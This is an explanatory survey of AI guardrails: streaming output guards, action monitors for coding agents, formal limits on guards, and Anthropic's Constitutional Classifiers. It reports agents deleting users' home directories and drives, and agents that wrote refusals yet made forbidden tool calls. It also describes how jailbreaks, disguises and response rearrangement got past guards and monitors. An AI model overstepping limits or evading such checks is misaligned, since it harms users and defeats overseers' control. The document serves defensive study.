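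For guards that read a policy, the language of the policy may also matter. Pakzad and Nissani tested this in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a study for Mozilla.ai, with 30 questions that asylum seekers might ask, each in English and Farsi. Three chat models answered the questions, and three guards judged every answer under both an English policy and a Farsi policy with the same meaning. Each guard's two verdicts on an answer should therefore have matched.

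One guard, Glider, gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale in 78 of 180 cases, or 43%. GPT-5-nano, which could only pass or fail an answer, changed its verdict in 10% to 21% of cases, depending on which chat model had written the answer. FlowJudge changed its score by two points in only 3 of 180 cases, mostly because it gave nearly everything a high score. Its scores were too high compared with a Farsi-speaking researcher's, especially for Farsi answers. Pakzad and Nissani ran Glider and FlowJudge only once, so some of Glider's changes may be random.

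The written explanations were also less reliable in Farsi. Glider criticised an answer for names that did not appear in it, and one guard treated a user as Syrian when the question mentioned no nationality. GPT-5-nano gave a failing grade to an answer about whether Croatian officials can demand access to a phone, on the grounds that it helped people evade the law.

A general list of harms would not cover some of the worst advice in this setting. Telling someone to contact their home country's embassy is normally harmless, but it can expose a political refugee to arrest. Pakzad and Nissani recommend naming such risks in the policy, with examples of safe and unsafe answers in each language people will use.

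## Stopping a response while it is being written

A guard model that judges finished responses is often too late, because most chat programs show each token as soon as the runtime produces it. A laptop that generates 12 tokens per second takes 25 seconds to write a 300-token answer, so a dangerous instruction in the second sentence may have been on the screen for 20 seconds before the guard runs. The program can hold the answer back until the guard has checked it, but then the user sees an empty window for those 25 seconds.

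A *streaming guard* scores a response token by token and can stop it midway. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an open-weight guard of this kind, with 0.8 billion parameters, from the company Astroware AI. The guard applies the same written rules as the company's earlier *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which screens only prompts.

The same prompt can get a safe answer from one model and a harmful one from another, so checking the prompt can't replace checking what the local model writes. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and had another model label the answers. At least 93% of the answers to prompts labelled malicious were safe, partly because many of those prompts were injection attempts that didn't ask for anything harmful. Of the 6,000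 prompts, 509 got a harmful answer from at least one model, but only 18 got one from all seven.

### A score after every token

After each token, a streaming guard estimates the probability that the response so far is unsafe, given the prompt:

pₜ = P(unsafe | x, r₁, r₂, …, rₜ)

Here x is the prompt and r₁ to rₜ are the first t tokens of the response. The guard needs the prompt as context because "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmless after a question about soup but not after one about explosives. HaloGuard 2.0 scores only the response.

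A whole-text guard could check a response as it is being written by rereading it at intervals, but the number of tokens it reads grows quickly. Qwen simulated this by resubmitting the text to its ordinary guard after every 32 new tokens. For a 320-token answer, the guard would read 32 + 64 + … + 320 = 1,760 tokens. A streaming guard reads each token once and keeps its internal state in memory. A small extra layer turns the state after each token into a probability, rather than the guard writing out a verdict, while the main model generates the next token.

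Qwen3Guard-Stream and HaloGuard 2.0 can stop a response while it is being written, as can Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, whose weights are not public. Judging partial text reduces accuracy somewhat. In Qwen's tests, the streaming guards scored about two F1 points lower on average than the whole-text versions.

### When to stop

A guard that waits longer has more evidence but lets more text through. Much of the evidence comes early, partly because a refusal is usually recognisable from its first words. Mishra and colleagues gave classifiers only the first 30% of each response, and they reached about 85% to 95% of their full-response score on a measure that combines precision and recall across thresholds. The study did not run a monitor that stopped responses, so it could not measure how much harmful text would appear before a response was stopped.

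HaloGuard 2.0 stops a response at the first token where either of these conditions holds:

- pₜ ≥ 0.975
- pₜ₋₁ ≥ 0.70 and pₜ ≥ 0.70

Suppose the first five scores are 0.10, 0.72, 0.40, 0.71 and 0.74:

| Token | Score | Previous score | Decision |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | none | Continue |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.10 | Continue |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.72 | Continue |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.40 | Continue |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.71 | Stop |

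A single threshold of 0.70 would have stopped this response at the second token, even though the score fell again immediately. Qwen3Guard-Stream also requires two flagged tokens in a row, but it has no exception for a single very high score. Lenin and colleagues added the exception so that the guard can stop a harmful answer only one token long. A rule that requires a long run of high scores would miss such answers, and most benchmarks contain so few of them that the fault would barely affect the results.

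Once the rule has fired, later low scores do not reverse the decision. The operator's program can then end the answer, replace the rest with a safe message, or let the answer finish and send it to a person for review.

Qwen tested another way to handle a stop, using a framework called CARE that deletes the most recent text and has the model try again. The framework kept a buffer of 40 tokens and allowed up to five retries. On a collection of mostly harmful prompts, a 4-billion-parameter model's share of safe responses rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, as judged by a larger Qwen model. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens, which would take about six seconds on the laptop described above.

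### Marking where harm begins

A streaming guard has to learn when a response becomes harmful, so one label for the whole response is not enough. Lenin and colleagues mark the *onset*, the first character of the earliest passage that makes a response unsafe. If a response repeats the question, adds a warning and then gives a dangerous procedure, the onset is where the procedure starts.

Suppose the onset is at token 41. Training then labels tokens 1 to 40 safe and every later token unsafe. The training loss is a weighted average of the error at each token:

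loss = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here eₜ is the same −log loss used to train other guard models, computed at token t, and wₜ is the token's weight. In the first phase of HaloGuard's training, tokens within 16 places of the onset (25 to 57 in this example) had a weight of 5, and the rest had 1. Mistakes near the onset therefore changed the model most.

To find where harmful content began in existing responses, Lenin and colleagues had a judge model quote the first harmful passage, then located the quotation in the text. They left out responses on which two judges disagreed. For later training data, they generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harmful text began.

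Qwen instead estimates the onset of unsafe content by testing possible continuations. For each token in an unsafe response, several language models continue the text from that point, and Qwen's whole-text guard classifies the results. If it labels at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, a large language model classifies the text up to that token without considering how it might continue. The onset is the first token that both tests mark as unsafe. The second test is needed because language models may continue even a harmless opening in a harmful way.

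*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) deliberately drops that second test. Its guard, StreamGuard, is trained to predict the average harmfulness of the possible continuations. If 12 of 16 continuations from a given token were clearly harmful and the other 4 clearly harmless, the target score at that token would be 0.75. The guard can therefore stop a response before it contains anything harmful, which protects the reader better, but its prediction may be wrong.

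### Stopping too early or too late

A guard that checks a response as it streams can make two kinds of error that one that checks the finished text cannot. It may stop an answer that would have remained safe, or stop a harmful one after the user has read the harmful part. Lenin and colleagues give the example of an answer that begins by explaining what someone would need to synthesise a compound, and could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a usable procedure. An ordinary F1 score counts any stop in a harmful response as a success, even one in the last sentence.

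Qwen measured timing on 813 unsafe responses in which people had marked the first harmful sentence. Qwen3Guard-Stream's first flag was in that sentence about 86% of the time. Kavumba and colleagues reran the test on the 8-billion-parameter version and counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence:

| Guard (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
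| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |

Both guards do well on this test, but it is easy. Harm begins in the first sentence of 91% of the responses, so the test gives little evidence of how the guards handle answers that turn harmful later. Every response is also unsafe, and a stop before the harm counts as on time, so a guard that stopped every response at its first token would score 100%.

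Guards seem to have a problem with stopping responses too early. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the harmful tokens in 300 responses, then compared these with the points where guards intervened. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to stop responses before the harm appeared. Fang and colleagues, who were presenting a competing guard, attribute this to the model relying too heavily on individual keywords. HaloGuard's developers found another possible cause in their own model.

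### A guard that judged the prompt and ignored the answer

The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 was trained on 478,532 responses, of which 144,721 were unsafe. Almost 98% of the unsafe ones were harmful from the first token, because models with weak safety training tend to start answering immediately. The guard could therefore do well in training by predicting from the prompt whether the answer would be harmful, without learning much from the answer itself.

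Lenin and colleagues tested for this shortcut with 332 matched pairs. Each pair had one prompt and two answers, one that stayed safe and one that became harmful partway through. The guard handled a pair correctly only if it stopped the harmful answer and let the safe one finish.

| Result of the matched-pair test | Share of pairs |
|---|---:|
| Stopped only the harmful answer (correct) | 13.9% |
| Stopped both answers | 45.8% |
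| Stopped neither answer | 40.4% |
| Stopped only the safe answer | 0% |

The guard treated the two answers alike in 86% of the pairs, which suggests that it was mostly judging the prompt they shared. The answers must have had some influence, since a guard that ignored them would have got every pair wrong. When the guard stopped a harmful answer, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began.

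Results on the ordinary benchmarks showed traces of the same fault. In an intermediate version of the guard, 37.4% of false positives came within the first three tokens, before the answer had much content. The average score at the first token was 0.59 for safe answers that the guard later stopped and 0.24 for safe answers it let through.

This shortcut defeats the purpose of an output guard. The guard may cut off a polite refusal to a harmful question, or let through a dangerous answer to a harmless one. An operator who already screens prompts would be running nearly the same check twice.

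### Corrective training

Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe, with no matching unsafe ones. This halved the false positive rate, but recall fell by 17 percentage points because the guard had started to treat whole topics as safe.

They then trained the guard on matched pairs in which one model had written the safe answers and another the unsafe ones. Accuracy on the matched-pair test rose from 13.9% to 88%, but F1 on the ordinary benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. They attribute this to the guard having partly learned to tell the two models apart. The matched-pair test can therefore be misleading too, if its pairs come from the same process as the training pairs.

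The final corrective set had 106,043 responses. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, using similar vocabulary and length, and another model checked the labels. About half the unsafe answers began with safe text. Lenin and colleagues trained a copy of the guard on this set, then averaged each of its parameters with the matching parameter of the original. In an earlier round, the corrected copy alone had scored lower on the benchmarks than the original.

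They tested the averaged model on 12,347 responses from six public collections. Macro F1 is the average of the six F1 scores:

| Measure | Before correction | Released model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Macro F1 | 72.8 | 83.6 |
| Recall | 69.8% | 80.5% |
| False positive rate | 23.0% | 14.3% |
| False positives | 1,465 | 912 |

The number of false positives fell by 38%. The released model also scored higher than the best Qwen3Guard-Stream model, which scored 81.0 and has five times as many parameters. It scored about the same as Qwen's best whole-text guards.

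That comparison favours HaloGuard, because its developers built the corrective set partly from the guard's mistakes on these same six collections. They blocked exact copies and near-duplicates of the test responses, but the new examples still targeted weaknesses that the tests had revealed. They also chose the stopping thresholds on the test data. When they instead chose the thresholds on one half of the data and tested on the other, macro F1 was 83.3, so tuning the thresholds on the test data accounts for little of the gain. This check did not remove the influence of the corrective examples.

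The benchmark gain is also weak evidence that the guard now catches harm that begins midway. Lenin and colleagues report no matched-pair result for the released model. In the earlier round, the averaged model caught 47.6% of the harm on their midway-onset measure. The corrected copy alone caught 72.6%, but its macro F1 was about five points lower. The researchers suggest that an operator who cares most about early detection might give the corrected copy more weight in the average. On WildGuardTest, one of the six collections, false positives fell sharply, but the released model missed 30.1% of the harmful responses, slightly more than the original model did.

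### Holding back a sentence at a time

Some harmful text can appear before a response is stopped, even when the stop is correct. Lenin and colleagues advise operators who cannot accept this for the most serious harms to hold back a short stretch of output. In the five-token example, a program that showed each token as soon as it passed would have displayed four tokens before the stop, but only two if it had waited for the next two tokens to pass as well.

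Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, hold back about a sentence at a time. Their guard checks one chunk while the main model writes the next, and the user sees only chunks that have passed. They estimated the delay by replaying responses that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with each check taking 36 milliseconds:

| Method | Added time per response |
|---|---:|
| One check at the end | 36 ms |
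| Pause after every chunk | 576 ms |
| Check while the next chunk is being written | 36 ms |

The last figure holds as long as the guard checks each chunk faster than the model writes one. At 320 tokens per second, the guard is too slow, and the added time rises to 102.5 milliseconds. The user also has to wait for the first chunk. At 20 tokens per second, a ten-token chunk takes half a second, which is short compared with waiting for the whole answer.

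Repeated checks give a guard more chances to raise a false alarm. If each of 16 checks had an independent 1% chance of wrongly stopping a safe response, the chance of at least one wrong stop would be 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. Real checks on the same response are not independent, but a guard built to judge finished text can still raise false alarms very often. On Yu and colleagues' own collection, the 8-billion-parameter whole-text Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 45.4% of safe responses at some point, compared with 12.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. SentGuard wrongly flagged an average of 7.4% across five collections and caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences.

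### Speed on a data-centre chip and at home

Lenin and colleagues timed HaloGuard 2.0 on an H100, a data-centre graphics chip. When the chip checks 64 responses at once, one step for all of them takes 23.7 milliseconds. Dividing that by 64 gives their headline figure of 0.37 milliseconds per token. A single response takes 22.2 milliseconds per token, which limits a single user to about 45 tokens per second. Most of that time is spent starting operations on the chip, which the developers expect to reduce with further engineering.

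None of these measurements shows how fast the guard runs on a home computer, but the size of its weights allows a rough estimate. At 16 bits per parameter, HaloGuard takes up 1.6 GB, so a laptop that reads memory at 50 GB per second needs at least 32 milliseconds per token to read the weights. An 8-billion-parameter chat model at 4 bits needs at least 80 milliseconds. If the two share the same memory, adding the guard would cut the maximum speed from about 12 tokens per second to about 9. Quantising the guard would reduce this slowdown, but its thresholds might then need to change, as with other guards.

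The guard's speed matters mainly in relation to the main model's. In tests by Kavumba and colleagues, streaming guards took between 24% and 97% of the time that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 needed to generate a token, but less than 10% of the time that the 70-billion-parameter version needed. Someone who runs a small, fast model therefore has less time to run the check without delaying the response.

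### Long answers, reasoning and other languages

HaloGuard's developers trained it on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. It scores longer responses using one window at the start and another at the end, which together cover about twice that length. The developers report that rearranging a response in simple ways got past an earlier version, and they have since changed the training and scoring to counter this.

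Many local models write out their reasoning before the final answer, but HaloGuard was trained only on final answers. Reasoning is harder to judge because it is informal and may discuss a harmful request at length before declining it. When Qwen tested its own streaming guard on 569 responses that included reasoning, the guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about two thirds of cases. HaloGuard also doesn't check tool calls, so an agent needs a separate control on its actions.

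A second version of HaloGuard covers 17 languages, but its main training data had no labels marking where the harmful content began. The developers therefore labeled each unsafe response in that data as harmful from its first token, the same pattern that had led the English guard to judge the prompt. In their tests, this version missed 4.6% of harmful responses in English and 22.2% in Hindi. It stops a response only after three high scores in a row, so it cannot stop a harmful answer of one or two tokens.

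## Limiting what a local agent can do, and what can be proved about a guardrail

Text guards such as HaloGuard check words that a person will read, whereas an *agent* is a program that acts on a model's words directly. It gives the model a list of tools, for example to read files or run commands, with instructions for calling them. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a Brazilian software company built for its developers. The model replies either with ordinary text or with a tool call, which names a tool and its inputs. The program carries out the call on the developer's machine, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. This repeats until the model replies with text alone.

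An agent's most useful tool runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. It is also the most dangerous, because one command can erase a folder or upload it to a stranger. The page for *leash*, which checks such commands, links to two user reports from late 2025 in which an agent deleted a home directory and another deleted a drive.

Guard models are a poor fit for this problem. According to *AgentTrust* (2026), Llama Guard classifies a disk-erasing command based on the surrounding text, not on the command's irreversibility. Refusals are also unreliable. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which agents wrote a refusal but still made the forbidden tool call. An *action monitor* instead checks each action before the agent carries it out.

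### One deletion request, rule by rule

*coding-guardrails* is a free action monitor for coding agents that use a local model. It is a proxy that checks the tool calls in the model's replies. One layer, called Forge, only repairs malformed calls and retries failed ones. Small models need this because errors add up. A model that gets 95% of steps right completes only 77% of five-step tasks, according to CAIS's *Forge*, a conference summary. The other layer has ten rules:

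| Rule | Default behaviour |
|---|---|
| Path safety | Blocks access outside the project folder |
| Command safety | Blocks destructive commands and administrator rights |
| Network | Blocks file uploads and requests for a cloud server's internal data |
| Sensitive files | Blocks changes to version history, build settings and login keys |
| Secrets | Blocks calls that contain passwords or access keys |
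| Session budget | Blocks after 100 file operations or 200 commands |
| Loop detection | Warns at 3 identical calls, blocks at 5 |
| Prerequisites | Warns if the model edits a file it has not read |
| Sequencing | Warns if the model changes code without running tests |
| Tool resolution | Warns if the model ignores an empty result or an error |

Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space, and the project folder is /home/ana/shop. The model proposes `sudo rm -rf /home/ana/photos`, which would delete the photos with administrator rights and without asking for confirmation. The command rule blocks the call because it uses `sudo`, and the photos folder is also outside the project.

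The model then proposes `rm -rf /home/ana/shop/build`, which would delete a folder of temporary files inside the project. The path is allowed, and the call contains no upload, secret or protected file, so the outcome depends on how the command rule defines "destructive". If it blocks every deletion of a whole folder, the agent can't do the job. If it blocks only very broad deletions, the call goes through, but so would the same command for `/home/ana/shop/data`, which might hold the only copy of the customer records. None of the ten rules takes into account whether the user can spare the folder. The session budget doesn't help much, since it counts a command that deletes ten thousand files as one command.

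Zup's agent has an approval mode that requires confirmation for edits and shell commands but not for reading files, because developers would not put up with being asked before every read. Many of them switched to the autonomous mode once they trusted the agent.

A correct block can also leave a task half done. If an agent tries to move a folder to a backup drive by copying it and then deleting the original, the path rule may block the copy because the drive is outside the project, while a lenient command rule allows the deletion. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that blocking unsafe actions one at a time does not ensure that the whole task ends safely. But *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a benchmark on which fixed checks raised task success, because the actions they blocked would have permanently corrupted records.

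### How much a command reveals

coding-guardrails' page mentions 233 software tests but gives no detection rate. Liu and colleagues measured one for their own command checker, CARE. It gives each command four scores: one for the kind of operation, one for the files it touches, one for known dangerous patterns and one for its structure. It then adds them up with weights, much as llm-fw does with phrases, and allows commands with low totals and blocks those with high ones. In between, it blocks a command if one piece of evidence is strong enough and otherwise asks a language model. It also treats reading and writing differently. By default, coding-guardrails blocks the whole /etc/ folder of system settings, so an agent can't even look up which version of Linux it is running on. CARE gives that lookup a low score but would give a change to the same folder a high one.

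On a test set with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless commands, CARE had an F1 of 85.6% and a false positive rate of 0.9%, and took 2.3 milliseconds per command. These figures imply that it missed about 24% of the dangerous commands. With its language model switched off, its F1 was 85.0%, compared with 72.6% for the best rival that used only fixed rules. Liu and colleagues say that CARE complements but does not replace a sandbox (a closed-off environment in which a program can do little damage).

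An operator can list the commands an agent may run instead of trying to recognise every dangerous one. Hexi's *Safety Model* describes an agent that may run only listed commands and work only inside its own folder. Such a list suits an agent with a narrow job, but a general coding agent needs so many commands that the list soon includes some that can do almost anything, such as one that runs a Python script.

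The rules also have to cover every tool. Pinto and colleagues found that restricting one tool achieves nothing if another can do the same thing. Whether the rules apply can also depend on how the user starts the agent. RondoFlow, a program for running AI assistants, can block commands when a user runs a single assistant interactively but not when several run as a team, according to its *Safety Rules*.

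### When a perfect guard can exist

Better engineering could fix many of these faults. In November 2026, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, published a theorem about the faults it can't fix. The theorem uses these definitions:

- A *policy* is a set of forbidden outputs. All other outputs are permitted.
- A *guard* is a program that takes a prompt and an output and always finishes with a verdict, "block" or "pass".
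- An *exact* guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.
- A policy is *decidable* if some algorithm can take any text and, after a finite number of steps, correctly answer whether the policy forbids it.

The theorem states that if a model can output any finite string of characters, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

One direction is easy. If an algorithm decides the policy, the operator can use that algorithm as the guard. For the other direction, suppose that someone has an exact guard. It can then decide the policy for any text w as follows:

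1. List all pairs of a prompt and a random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices) in some order.
2. Run the model on each pair until it outputs w. The search must end, because the model can output any string.
3. Give the guard w and the prompt that produced it.
4. Take the guard's verdict as the answer. It is correct because the guard is exact.

These steps always finish and always give the right answer, so the policy is decidable. Therefore, nobody can build an exact guard for an undecidable policy, even with a language model. Any guard for such a policy also makes infinitely many mistakes. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could list them in a table and correct them, which would produce an exact guard.

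A list of banned phrases is a decidable policy because a program can search any text for them and always finish. Bitmill's *Warden*, another command checker, combines its more than 300 patterns into a finite automaton, a simple machine that checks for matches by reading each character once. Warden can therefore enforce its list exactly, but this doesn't guarantee that the list contains every dangerous command.

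The policy "forbid every program that would ever delete a file, and permit all others" is undecidable. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P in a simulation, where it can't touch any files, and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file exactly when P stops. A guard that applied this policy exactly could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

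### Stopping the action instead of predicting it

Monitoring is easier than guarding because a monitor can wait until the program is about to delete something. Amer and colleagues define a monitor as a program that uses all the actions so far to check each new action just before it happens, and can stop the run. Their second theorem states that an exact monitor exists if and only if there is an algorithm that decides which sequences of actions are forbidden.

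If the policy is a fixed list of harmful actions, a monitor only has to check whether the program's next action is on the list. It can therefore enforce "never delete a file" exactly, blocking every deletion and nothing else. No guard can do this by reading the program beforehand.

The result holds only if the list is precise, every action passes through the monitor, and the monitor can stop each one. "Delete a file" can be precise enough, but "delete a file that the user still needs" can't, which is why the folders in Ana's project caused trouble.

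coding-guardrails doesn't fully meet the second condition either, because it checks tool calls rather than individual file operations. When a tool call starts a script, the monitor checks one command, while the script may go on to delete hundreds of files. A control in the operating system's kernel, such as the ActPlane control that Toyoda and colleagues tested, is closer to the monitor in the theorem.

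Some actions are harmful because of their content. Writing a file is an ordinary operation, but the file may contain malware. If the policy on that content is undecidable, no monitor that has to approve the file before delivering it can be exact, just as no guard can be.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems set no minimum for a guard's average error. An undecidable policy forces infinitely many mistakes, but they could all be on strings that no user will ever see. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of use and any error rate above zero, there is a guard that blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. Such a guard could, for instance, allow only a finite list of permitted outputs that covers nearly all of the traffic. No general method can build these guards for an undecidable policy, but because they exist, the theorem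 is not evidence that guardrails do not work. Measuring how often a particular guard fails requires statistical testing.

Real models also don't meet the theorem's main condition. The sample set-up for coding-guardrails limits each answer to 8,192 tokens, so the model has a huge but finite number of possible outputs. In principle, an enormous table could therefore serve as an exact guard, but if the policy is undecidable, no algorithm can produce the right table for every length limit.

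A low average error is little comfort against an attacker, who looks for the cases where the guard fails. Amer and colleagues give a lower limit for the expected loss per use:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ is the attacker's chance of success and λ is the smallest loss from a success. If one use in 1,000 is an attack, one attack in five succeeds and each success costs at least €10,000, the expected loss is at least €2 per use, even if the guard almost never errs on ordinary traffic.

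Amer and colleagues therefore advise against promising that a system will "never" produce some kind of harmful content. A policy should state what error rate is acceptable, for which use and against which attacker. They also argue that blocking more content is not necessarily safer, since a guard may withhold a warning that somebody needed. That argument is ethical and does not follow from the mathematics.

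### Two monitors with machine-checked proofs

Some developers now prove properties of their monitors in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for customer-service agents in Lean. Their monitor allows a tool call only if at least one permission applies, every requirement is met, no prohibition applies and no check has failed with an error. One requirement is that the customer has confirmed the exact exchange the agent is about to make. Sankar and colleagues proved that the monitor's verdict always agrees with the formal meaning of the rules.

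They tested the monitor with five open-weight Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, sizes that many local operators use. Without the monitor, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed a customer's data. With it, they made none. When the monitor also identified the broken rule to the model, the share of completed tasks hardly changed (70.9%, compared with 72.7% without the monitor).

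The proof covers only the rules that the team wrote in Lean, which were the enforceable part of a longer policy in plain English. A language model that judged the conversations against the English policy found violations in 6.5% of them with the monitor, compared with 9.7% without it. The judge makes mistakes, so these rates are approximate.

A proof also doesn't make a policy practical. In a separate test on prompt injection, the monitor cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents' success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because they were allowed to read data but not to change anything.

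*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Google DeepMind, handles scripts by running each command in a disposable copy of the file system. It records what the command does there and holds back its network requests. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real system. Otherwise, it discards them.

Tether also tracks where sensitive data goes. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file and then uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second, because copying the data gave the report file the inventory's "sensitive" label. A checker that looks at each command separately would have to treat both uploads the same way.

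Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions from two benchmarks:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless sessions wrongly blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Claude Code's Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode uses a language model to review commands, and it missed attacks inside scripts. The 100% figure covers only sessions where Tether could trace and model every action. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the sessions in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other are beyond any formal monitor, because the harm lies in the meaning of what the agent writes, such as a malicious change to a file it is allowed to edit. They also refined the policy by running it on benchmark sessions until it no longer blocked too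 many harmless ones, so the 4.7% is probably lower than the rate an operator would get on new tasks.

The Tether team proved seven properties of the policy, including that secret data never leaves the machine. The proofs are about abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", which Tether has to work out from the low-level calls a program makes to the operating system. The team has not proved that this translation is correct. When they set an AI agent to attack an early version, 40% of its attempts succeeded, partly because the translation missed some operations. After two rounds of fixes, none succeeded. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for another system but has the same gap, since one of its stated assumptions is that actions have no effects outside the verified description.

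### A proof that a halted system stays halted

*Exploring a fail-closed, pre-semantic safety kernel for LLMs (research prototype)*, posted to Google's developer forum, makes a much smaller formal claim. The kernel is a short program written in Rust that does not read any text. The host, the software that runs the model, sends it numbers that measure how far the model's internal behaviour deviates from normal. The kernel returns "continue" or "halt", and once it has returned "halt", it never returns "continue" again.

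The developer wrote a model of this last property in TLA⁺, a language for describing how a system moves from one state to the next. It is a *safety property*, which the documentation for TLA⁺ informally describes as "nothing bad happens". Here the bad event is a return from "halt" to "continue":

if the kernel is halted at step t, it is halted at step t + 1

The property is useful because a model that misbehaves should not be able to get itself restarted. But a kernel that never halts also has the property, since it never enters the halted state it must not leave, and so does a kernel that halts as soon as it starts. Having the property therefore doesn't show that a kernel is good at detecting misbehavior.

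Suppose the kernel halts when the deviation score exceeds 0.8. If the scores are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, it halts at the second and stays halted at the third, as the formal model requires. If an agent proposes to delete the wrong folder and the score is 0.2, the kernel lets it continue, and the property still holds. In the terms of Amer and colleagues, "halt above 0.8" is a decidable policy and easy to enforce exactly. The hard part is finding a score that rises when the language model is about to do harm, and the post offers no evidence that its signals do.

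The property also doesn't cover the software around the kernel. The host has to measure the signals correctly and stop the model when the kernel returns "halt". The kernel has no side effects, so it can't save its own state, and a restart would clear the halt unless the host had stored it. The TLA⁺ model describes the design, so the developer would also need to check that the Rust code matches the design.

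The post describes the kernel as a research prototype, does not claim it is ready for production and invites feedback. A useful next step would be to record the signals during harmful and harmless runs, choose a threshold and measure the errors on new runs. False alarms matter more than usual because every halt is permanent. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless run with 1,000 checks would have a 63% chance of being halted.

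## How prototypes differ from vetted production systems

The safety kernel and most of the filters described so far are *prototypes*. One person or a small team wrote each of them, tested it on between a handful and a few thousand examples, and published the results. A *production system* serves large numbers of people every day, and its owner employs staff to monitor and repair it. It is *vetted* if people other than its builders have tried to break it. Anthropic and Apple have each published enough about a production system to allow a comparison. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen traffic to its Claude models on servers the company controls, while Apple's guardrails run on the user's phone or laptop.

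### The first Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop *universal jailbreaks*, methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Making such a weapon takes many steps, so one jailbroken answer helps an amateur much less than a method that works for every step.

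The system used one guard model to check prompts and another to check responses as they were generated. The team wrote what they call a constitution, which lists permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. They then had a language model generate training examples from these lists. When the rules change, the team can generate new examples and retrain the guards.

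Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its guard, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The team traced one apparent success to a fault in the surrounding software, which had let through up to 128 more tokens after the guard flagged a response.

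That early version, which underwent 3,000 hours of human testing, refused far more requests than later versions. The team then trained smaller guards focused on chemical weapons and tested them with automated attacks. The model refused over 95% of the attacks with these guards, compared with 14% without them. The guards raised the share of refused requests on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation. Because the human testing and the 0.38-point increase come from different versions, neither is evidence about the other version.

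### A probe and a classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first attacked the older design again, and testers got past it with disguises that a guard could not recognise from the prompt or the response alone. Disguise also makes the model's answers worse. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

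The team responded with an *exchange classifier*, a guard model that reads each response together with its prompt. It was harder to fool than the old pair of guards but used 50% more computation. To reduce that, the team needed a lightweight way to choose which exchanges the classifier should read.

They chose an *activation probe*. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. These numbers hold a lot of information about the text, including signs that an exchange is harmful. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

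z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations at one token, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a constant. The score z is a *logit*, and the formula used for small classifiers turns it into a probability. The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes a few hundred thousand operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard with 4 billion parameters.

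The probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing. If the score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a guard model that Anthropic trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table shows three invented cases. In all three, the system is assumed to escalate an exchange if the probe's score is above 0 and to refuse if the final score is above 0.

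| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | Final score | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Soup recipe | −5 | not run | none | Allowed |
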